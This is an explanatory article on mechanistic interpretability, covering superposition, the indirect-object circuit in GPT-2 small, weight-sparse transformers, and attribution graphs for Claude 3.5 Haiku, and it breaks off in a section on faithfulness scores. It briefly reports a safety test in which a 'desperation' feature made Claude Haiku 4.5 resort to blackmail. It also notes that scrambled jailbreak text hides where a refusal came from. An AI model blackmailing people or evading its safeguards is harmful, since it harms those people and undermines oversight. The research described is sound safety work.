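# From interpreting specific behaviours in specific AI models to interpreting any behaviour in any model

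## What it means to explain one behaviour, and what it would mean to explain any

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a large set of arithmetic operations. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the constants in those operations, the weights, a little at a time until the outputs fit a set of examples. No programmer writes down the method the network ends up using, so researchers try to recover it from the weights, roughly as an engineer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. They have partly or almost fully recovered the method for some behaviours of some networks. Nobody can yet explain an arbitrary behaviour of an arbitrary network and be sure the explanation is right.

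According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, historically focused on the larger aim of understanding networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team has since moved much of its effort to nearer-term safety work.

### From text to a prediction

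Most current language models are transformers. Given some text, a transformer computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that much later work has adopted.

The model first looks up each token in a table to get a vector, or list of numbers, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in, so the stream is a running total. After the last layer, a second table converts the total at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which the model turns into probabilities. Because layers only add to the stream, much later layers can still use what an early layer wrote unless something in between cancels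 it. The stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can be tens of thousands wide in large ones.

A layer has two parts. One part, the attention heads, moves information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight to put on that token and each one before it, then copies a transformed version of what the stream holds at the heavily weighted positions. Researchers can study where a head copies from separately from what it copies. In "The capital of France is", a head might carry information about "France" to the last position, where the model predicts the next token.

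The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. For example, a neuron might respond when the stream holds both "capital" and "France", and raise the score of "Paris".

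Plain algebra can explain very small transformers. A transformer with no layers has only its embedding and unembedding tables, so it predicts the next token from the current one alone. The best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". With one layer of attention heads and no MLPs, the model can also apply rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and B is the current token, C becomes more likely". Elhage and colleagues showed how to multiply out the weights and read these rules from the resulting table.

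### Features, circuits and the experiments that find them

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. For example, the residual stream at the word "France" is a vector of activations. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that activations represent, such as "this word names a country". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat features as directions: the more strongly the property is present, the further the activation vector extends in that direction. They found "feature" hard to define, and of three candidate definitions they leaned towards one on which a feature is, roughly, anything that a large enough network would devote a neuron to. Researchers who hope to list every feature in a model therefore have no settled definition of a feature.

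Features also don't line up neatly with neurons. One well-known neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues produced this effect in a small network trained to compress 20 features into 5 numbers and then recover them, using the formula x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Here W compresses the features, its transpose Wᵀ unpacks them, b is a constant offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When many features were active at once, the network stored the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it began to store extra ones on directions already in use, at first in opposite pairs. The same network without the ReLU never did this. Overlap does little harm when two features seldom occur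 together, and the ReLU can filter out some of the interference. The experiment proves that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how much carries over to real networks. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its classic evidence.

If features do overlap, researchers usually separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries. Training penalises it for inaccurate reconstruction and for using many entries. The stream at the word "Rome" might be rewritten as the sum of one entry that is active on Italian subjects and another that is active on capital cities. A person or another model supplies those labels afterwards, by looking at what else activates each entry. Ayonrinde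 and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone who uses this method has already accepted that features are sparse and lie along directions.

A circuit is a subset of components or features, with their connections, that produces a behaviour. Suppose a story introduces a character with the made-up name Tamsin Orrell, and "Tamsin" appears again a page later. Many transformers will predict "Orrell" next, even though the name isn't in their training data. Two attention heads can do this together. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before. The later head uses that record to find the token that followed "Tamsin" last time and raises that token's score. Researchers call the later head an induction head and the pair an induction circuit.

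Researchers find out which parts matter by interfering with them. Ablation replaces an activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. If zeroing the output of the earlier head stops the model from predicting "Orrell", the prediction depended on that head. When the replacement value comes from another input, the method is called activation patching. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with capital cities. Researchers save an activation from a run on a prompt about the capital of Italy and insert it into a run on the same prompt about France. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation carried the information about the country.

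To find a circuit, a researcher usually starts by choosing a task and writing prompts for it. They then divide the network into parts, use interventions of this kind to find the parts that matter, and work out what each one contributes. These later steps all depend on the chosen task and prompts.

### When a behaviour counts as explained

Researchers can read every activation in a network exactly, repeat any run, and change any number at will, but this access doesn't amount to an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the researcher's position to that of a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell. An explanation would be a description much shorter than the full record, from which a person could predict what the network will do. The description must also be understandable to a person, which a zip file is not, even though it is short.

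They also distinguish two standards. Behavioural faithfulness requires the explanation to give the same outputs as the model. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate values that the explanation predicts at each layer to be close to the model's activations, over a stated set of inputs. For example, one person might multiply 36 by 25 using long multiplication, while another takes a quarter of 3,600. Both get 900, and an account of the first person's method would predict the second person's answers perfectly but be wrong about how she reached them. Comparing answers would reveal the error only on a problem where the shortcut fails. The usual faithfulness score measures how much of a behaviour remains when researchers ablate everything outside the proposed circuit, so it tests behavioural faithfulness.

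How accurate an explanation must be depends on its purpose. A rough account is enough for nudging a model's tone, but not for guaranteeing something about a safety-critical system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one only ever interprets a network at some scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. A request to explain any behaviour therefore needs to specify how much error is acceptable.

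### Two ways to generalise

An explanation of one behaviour in one model can be extended to more behaviours or to more models. "Model" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, parameters and training data, so two networks with the same design and training text are different models if they started from different random weights. An explanation can cover one or many behaviours in one or many models, and each of these four cases has its own kind of successful claim.

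| | One model | Many models |
|---|---|---|
| **One behaviour** | On prompts of this form, these parts of this model name a country's capital, by these steps. | Models of this kind name capitals by the same steps, and here is how to find the parts in a new one. |
| **Any behaviour** | Choose anything this model does, and this procedure will explain it to a stated accuracy or report that it failed. | Choose a model and anything it does, and the same procedure will do the same. |

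Most published successes explain one behaviour in one model. The best known explains how a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, predicts the right name to finish a sentence about two people.

Moving right along the top row requires saying what it would mean for two models to have the same circuit. Coordinates such as "layer 3, head 1" can't identify a circuit across models, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott suggests five things that might match instead. The least demanding is function, which matches if each model has heads that do a certain job. Heads might also sit at a similar relative depth, emerge at a similar point in training (after two billion tokens, say), connect to other heads in the same way, or occupy the same region of the space of possible weights. A match in function shows a researcher that there is something to find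 in the next model, while a match in depth or wiring also shows where to look. By Trott's count, induction heads meet every standard except occupying the same region of weight space. A researcher must also specify which models the claim covers, and nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like.

In the bottom left cell, "any behaviour" can mean two things. It can mean that someone can name any behaviour and get an explanation, or that researchers have a description of the whole model, from which they could learn about behaviours nobody had thought to name. Safety arguments tend to need the second. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives examples of what researchers would like to establish, such as that a model will never lie or will never manipulate its users. Such a claim covers every input, including kinds that no test set contains. Explaining many individual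 behaviours can't establish it, because the lie might come from a behaviour nobody has explained. Olah tentatively proposes finding a complete set of features, which researchers could go through and in that sense cover everything the model might do. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and it requires solving superposition and coping with very large numbers of features.

The last cell depends a lot on universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits. If it held in full, Olah writes, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features, and work on one model would carry over to the next. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and hope that those stopped changing every year. But a general method does not strictly need universality. A procedure that found each model's peculiar mechanisms quickly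 and reliably would also count as success, just as doctors can use one scanner on patients with very different illnesses. The method does need a weaker assumption, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and offer it as a conjecture. They also grant that a model may have memorised some answers or may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb, and for those behaviours an accurate explanation could be little more than a long list.

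Even the ability to explain any behaviour in any model would have a limit, because mechanistic explanations cover the network, whereas people mostly deal with systems that combine a network with tools, repeated calls and sometimes other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect explanations of the network alone to fall short where the surrounding system contributes much of the behaviour.

### Coverage, correctness and cost

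Explaining any behaviour in any model involves three requirements that a single case study need not meet. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT and many other institutions, treats all three as unsolved.

A method has coverage if it works on behaviours that weren't chosen for being easy. Sharkey and colleagues call the opposite habit "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. The habit is reasonable in a young science. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs, at a time when GPT-3 had 96 layers with MLPs throughout. It reported much less success with MLPs and called this a major weakness. But success on chosen cases is weak evidence of how often a method would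 succeed on cases drawn at random. Even within a single behaviour, a circuit that accounts for one prompt template may not account for another.

Correctness means being able to tell when an explanation is wrong. Olah gives an example from image models of how easily this can be missed. Suppose a researcher expects to find a dog-head detector and trains a simple classifier on some layer's activations. The classifier may succeed even if the layer has no such detector, because the layer already detects snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very well. In a case study, a careful team can spend months ruling out such mistakes. A general method has to detect them itself, on behaviours for which nobody knows the answer beforehand. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish explanations that are merely plausible from those that are faithful to the model, and list validating explanations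 as an open problem.

Explaining any behaviour in any model also requires that the work not start afresh each time. Circuit analysis has relied heavily on skilled manual effort, and large dictionaries take a lot of compute to train. Automation can reduce the effort, but it can also make the explanations less correct. Olah worries about relying on AI to audit the safety of AI, since we would then need grounds for trusting the auditor. The work also recurs with each new model, because its weights are new, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open how far the methods or conclusions from one model will carry over to another.

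## Case studies of single behaviours

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out most of how the model does this, and their account covers 26 of its 144 attention heads. Later case studies have tried to describe parts smaller than a whole head, or to explain behaviours in much larger models.

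### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

One way to solve the task is to list the names in the sentence, cross out any that appears twice, and say the one that remains. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-2 small does something similar. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The average gap between the two scores was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

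They also needed sentences with the same grammar but no correct answer, so they used three different names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". Because no name repeats, the activations carry information about the grammar but not about which name is the answer.

"Interpretability in the Wild" introduced path patching to trace the circuit. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for every later part of the model, so a researcher can't tell whether the head affects the answer directly or through another head. Path patching replaces the output only in the input to one chosen recipient. If the gap between the two names then shrinks, the link from that head to that recipient was helping the model choose the right name.

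Wang and colleagues started with the final scores as the recipient and worked backwards. Three late heads, called "name movers", directly raised the right name's score. At the last position, they put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary", and they copy whichever name they attend to. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed many names through the heads' weights. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, called "negative name movers", lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the damage when the model is wrong.

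Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". A head uses a vector called its query to determine where to attend, so they made the name movers' queries the recipient. Four heads in the middle layers had an important effect through these queries. These heads attend from the last position to the second "John", and their output shifts the name movers' attention away from that name. The researchers named them S-inhibition heads, with S for "subject". Their output carries both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and the position has the larger effect.

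The S-inhibition heads depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads, with help from previous token heads, attend to the word after the first "John". Induction heads usually help to predict that a repeated token will be followed by the same token as before. Here the model uses their output as a pointer to a position, so a researcher who had labelled them by their usual function would have misread this circuit.

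The researchers nearly missed eight of the 26 heads. When they switched off all the name movers at once, they expected the model to fail, but the gap between the names fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying. Most of these backup name movers resemble the originals to some degree, but they don't normally produce the answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 learned to compensate because its training randomly switched off parts of the network. Whatever the cause, this compensation complicates ablation, because removing a component can change what the others do. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that the component was inactive.

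The circuit kept 87% of the gap when all the other heads were replaced by their averages. It also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of John left it at 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this trick without the circuit.

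The largest omission is the MLPs, which the researchers left untouched in their main experiments. Switching off any one MLP after the first did little harm, but switching off all of these later MLPs together left the model unable to do the task. The MLPs therefore contribute something essential that the 26 heads don't account for. The researchers also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, they again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but some of those heads didn't attend to either name.

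### Models trained to have small circuits

Each head in GPT-2 small is large and does many jobs, so a circuit made of heads leaves much of what happens inside each one unexplained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to find circuits made of individual neurons and weights by training a different kind of model, a weight-sparse transformer.

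In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so every neuron connects to every number in the residual stream. Gao and colleagues forced most weights to zero by keeping only the largest in each matrix after each training step, and they kept fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread one concept over many places, so training favours keeping concepts separate.

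They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched automatically for the fewest parts that could do it to a set standard while every other part was frozen at its average value. Each part is a single neuron, or a single channel that an attention head or MLP reads or writes.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, few enough to follow completely:

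1. At the opening mark, the first MLP computes two numbers. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects that a quotation mark is there. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. Much later, when the string needs closing, a head in layer 10 uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the type to the current position.
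3. A positive number there favours a double mark and a negative number favours a single one.

The circuit does the task almost perfectly by itself. Across the tasks, circuits from sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits from dense models that predicted Python equally well. When Gao and colleagues instead removed a circuit and left the rest of the model running, performance on the circuit's task collapsed.

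Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict an error that would have been harder to guess. This circuit determines whether the sparse model closes a Python list with one bracket or two, which depends on how deeply the list is nested. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. But the average shrinks as a list gets longer, even if the nesting stays the same. The researchers therefore expected the model to treat long nested lists as flat, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which is some evidence that they use this method too.

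Some of the circuits are less clean. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of its description add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without already knowing the task. In more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several parts that also do other work. Even in these small models, interpreting a circuit by hand took a researcher about a day.

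The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but worse at prediction. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

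Gao and colleagues therefore succeeded with models built to be explained. Wang and colleagues had to work with GPT-2 small as it was, as anyone trying to explain an arbitrary model would. Gao and colleagues began to address that problem by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model and translated the change back, the dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second example, about when a line of code should end in a colon. Both examples used the same four-layer dense model.

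*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, unlike in the dense models used for comparison. This supports the idea that sparse training makes a network easier to interpret, but this method doesn't help interpret dense networks that already exist.

### Tracing single prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

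In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for interpreting models that were not built to be interpretable. It leaves the original model unchanged and trains a more readable replacement for part of it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

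The stand-in replaces the MLPs. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If xˡ is the stream at layer l, the features there have activations

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ)

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output at layer l is the sum of what all the features up to that layer write to it:

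ŷˡ = W_dec¹→ˡ a¹ + … + W_decˡ→ˡ aˡ

Training penalises the squared difference between this prediction and the real output, as well as the use of many features. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 are active on an average token.

Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many layers, give shorter accounts of a model's computation than ordinary transcoders do. Models often strengthen one concept over several layers, which ordinary transcoders represent as a chain of nearly identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features with ordinary transcoders, and the cross-layer version collapsed this chain into the first layer. But if the original model does build up the concept step by step, the shorter account is wrong about how the model works. "Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized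 to learn Unfaithful Circuits", a February 2026 post on GreaterWrong, raises this concern.

Replacing every MLP with its transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model, which on its own is only a rough copy of the original. For a smaller, 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts, excluding prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. So the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they want to study. They measure the transcoder's error at each layer and position and add it back as an "error node". They also fix the attention patterns, meaning how much each head attends to each token, at their values from the original run. The outputs then match the original model's exactly on that prompt, but this doesn't show that the features explain them, because the error nodes supply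 whatever the features miss.

An attribution graph is a map of this local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is simple multiplication:

edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes saying "Austin". The edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can see how much of that input came from each source.

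Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. An algorithm ranks nodes by their total influence on the output across all paths and removes the least influential. At the default setting, this cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group features with related meanings by hand and draw a much simpler diagram of how the groups interact.

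The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers push a group of features in the original model to the opposite of their normal activity and check whether other features and the answer change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groupings before looking at these results.

#### A question with two steps

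Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both routes. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features then lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin".

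The interventions support this picture. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. In the most persuasive test, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a second prompt, about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas should have made no difference. The test shows that the intermediate step matters on this prompt, but not how often Haiku relies on shortcuts for similar questions.

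#### Planning a rhyme

Language models produce text one token at a time, so Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to improvise its poetry, looking for a rhyme only at the end of a line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph linked "rabbit" back to the line break, where features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before Haiku began the second line.

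When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". The same change at any other token they tried had no effect on the last word. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison.

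They then tried the intervention on 25 randomly chosen poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. This is better evidence than one couplet. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or the transcoder had no features for some of the words it was planning, and they can't tell which with this method.

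#### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing.

One cause of failure is that a graph shows what information attention heads moved but not why they moved it. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the important step, which is that the heads attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Researchers could already explain this in two-layer models in 2021. The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku picks option B, and the graph shows the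 influence of option B's tokens but not how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Another cause is error nodes. The largest Haiku transcoder has a reconstruction error of about 22%. This error matters most on unusual text, which the transcoder predicts badly. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware, disguised by scrambling the words, and Haiku refused. Nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious problem for safety work because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual text on purpose.

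The graphs also omit features that are inactive because something suppressed them, and sometimes their inactivity determines the answer. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that familiar names switch off. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, we have to explain why those features are inactive.

In the 18-layer model, studied with the method used on Haiku, the strength of one feature's influence on another in the graph correlated fairly well with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. But when the same change was made in the local replacement model and the original model, its effects were similar one layer later and diverged substantially over more layers.

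Anthropic's researchers partly filled the attention gap in July 2025 with "Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions", published in the Transformer Circuits Thread. The paper explains why a head attends from one token to another by finding pairs of features, one at each token, that raise or lower its attention. The extension confirmed some mechanisms that the team could only guess at in March. Many questions about attention remain open, and Gao and colleagues point out that the computation often spreads over many heads, so the resulting circuits are rarely simple.

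### Counting characters to break a line

Attention is central to Anthropic's most detailed study with these tools, which examines how a model predicts line breaks. Lines in source code, old emails and court rulings often stay below a fixed width. To predict where a line breaks, a model has to work out how many characters the line has used, how wide lines are in this document, and whether the next word will fit. The input gives none of this directly, because the model receives tokens as identification numbers without their lengths.

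Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They took ordinary prose, removed the line breaks and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku was predicting the breaks accurately at every width. The researchers first tried patching and simple classifiers without looking at features. This was unsuccessful, partly because they were searching for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They then used an attribution graph to find the right quantities: the character count, the line width, and the number of characters remaining.

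Ten features represent the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, with neighbouring ranges overlapping. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a winding curve that fits almost entirely in six dimensions of the residual stream. The ten features are pieces of this simpler structure. A winding curve can keep 150 counts apart using vectors of similar size, whereas on a straight line the counts would either crowd together or need very large numbers.

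The model builds the curve and uses it in stages:

1. Heads in the first two layers estimate the count. Roughly, each one estimates how many tokens have passed since the last line break, multiplies by an average token length of about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Together they give a better estimate than any one head.
2. Other heads compare the count with the line width. Their weights rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the head attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and their combined output says how many characters remain.
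3. Near the end of the model, the characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the stages by intervention. Removing the six dimensions that hold the count damaged predictions of line breaks and little else. Replacing the activations with those for a different count changed whether Haiku broke the line. They also noticed that some counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of changes to computer code. When they inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, the heads attended to it and the model became much less likely to predict the line break. They tested 180 two-character insertions in all. Most had a moderate effect, and the few that had a large effect mostly came from code.

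The study explains more of its chosen behaviour than the Dallas and rhyming cases do, but not all of it. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Haiku combines several earlier lines into an estimate of the width, how it allows for uncertainty in its count, or how it handles words made of several tokens. They went from ten features to one curve by hand, knowing that the quantity was a number they could vary. They say this approach takes a lot of researchers' time and may be hard to apply to concepts that nobody knows how to put on a scale.

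A smaller experiment supports the curve's role. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (ICML 2026) follows a small transformer as it learns to break lines at a fixed width. The curve appears fairly abruptly, around when the predictions become accurate. Removing the subspace that contains it does no harm early in training but increasing harm as the curve forms.

### Features that look alike

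All the tracing studies depend on labels for features, and labels based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found such errors when they studied addition in Haiku, where they could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had thought one feature stood for "the sum ends in 5", but it actually stood for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They wondered how much worse the mistakes must be for subjects such as refusal, where nobody can check every case.

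Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that several features related to green are active when a Claude model answers that grass is green. Two of them have similar top passages and promote similar words, but suppressing the first changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. They traced the difference to the later features each one feeds. The second mainly feeds features for colour codes in web design. So they asked the model for the colour code for green and suppressed the second feature again, which changed the answer to the code for blue.

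They repeated the exercise with ten groups of three to five look-alike features, in which only one feature per group affected the answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to affect the answer. On their scale, a perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5. With only the top passages, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the downstream features improved this to 0.381, and adding the words each feature promotes brought it to 0.355. The researchers had picked the features in each group for their similarity, so labels are probably more informative in ordinary cases. But the same problem arose in a safety test, where only one of several "desperation" features could make Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail. Anthropic presents the work as an early result.

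Other work in 2026 has tried to reduce the resources that tracing needs and make it easier to use. In April, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced additions to Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) proposes having language models do the labelling. Anthropic has meanwhile published work on other methods. RSS Parrot's feed of its publications includes a May 2026 method that trains Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary language without using a circuit.

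### How researchers chose the behaviours

Wang and colleagues chose their task because it is linguistically meaningful and because a person can write down an algorithm for it. Gao and colleagues wrote simple, unambiguous tasks, then chose the three circuits they would interpret by hand because those circuits looked simple. Gurnee and colleagues recommend choosing behaviours that the model performs consistently well, because these are more likely to have crisp mechanisms. This is sensible advice for learning how a mechanism works, but results from behaviours chosen this way can't be used to estimate how often mechanisms are crisp.

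Lindsey and colleagues also selected their cases after the fact, making graphs for many prompts and writing up the ones that revealed something interesting. They call these "undoubtedly a biased sample". They present the cases as existence proofs, and the selection doesn't weaken them for that purpose, since one well-tested example is enough to establish that Haiku can plan a rhyme. However, someone who read only the case studies would think the method nearly always works, but its users found it satisfying about a quarter of the time.

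Even that figure probably overstates how well the tools would work on arbitrary behaviours. The researchers chose the prompts, presumably with some idea of what their tools could handle, and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. Insight is also a lower standard than a complete and correct explanation. The easy cases also differ in kind from the rest, since the answer is often a single token, the model usually gets it right, and the interesting step happens where the tools can detect it. Success on them is weak evidence that the tools could explain a long conversation in which a model gradually goes wrong.

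Well-understood cases also attract more study. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to indirect objects in GPT-2 small because the answer is one token, the templates are easy to vary and the results can be compared with earlier work. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* tests its method on short factual prompts in the small open model Gemma-2-2B, describes a plan to extend it to the capital of every US state, and makes no claim about longer reasoning. Reusing a known case is valuable because it gives researchers an answer to check against, which few explanations have.

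The indirect-object circuit is a less reliable test for AI systems that do interpretability themselves, because they may recall the published answer instead of finding the circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and gives head numbers that it says come from published work and tutorials. The response credits the discovery to Anthropic, although Wang and most of the team worked at Redwood Research.

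Researchers have less choice over which cases they study when they draw them from a benchmark. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* studies models' mistakes on realistic benchmarks. It uses a different attribution method from Anthropic's to look for the parts of the input and the network that made a model prefer the wrong token to the right one. The method gave informative results for only some of the failures.

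## Scoring an explanation of one behaviour

Wang and colleagues reported that their 26 heads keep 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. Researchers judge most proposed circuits by this kind of score, called faithfulness. But other teams have since given the same circuit scores from 64% to well over 100% on the same task, because the score depends on how they ablate the rest of the model.

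### Faithfulness

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use this formula:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

The scores can come from any measure of how well the model does the task. For indirect objects, the measure is usually the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. As an invented example, suppose the gap averages 3.6 in the full model, 0.2 when every part is ablated, and 3.1 when only the circuit runs normally. The circuit's faithfulness is then (3.1 − 0.2) / (3.6 − 0.2) = 2.9 / 3.4, or about 85%.

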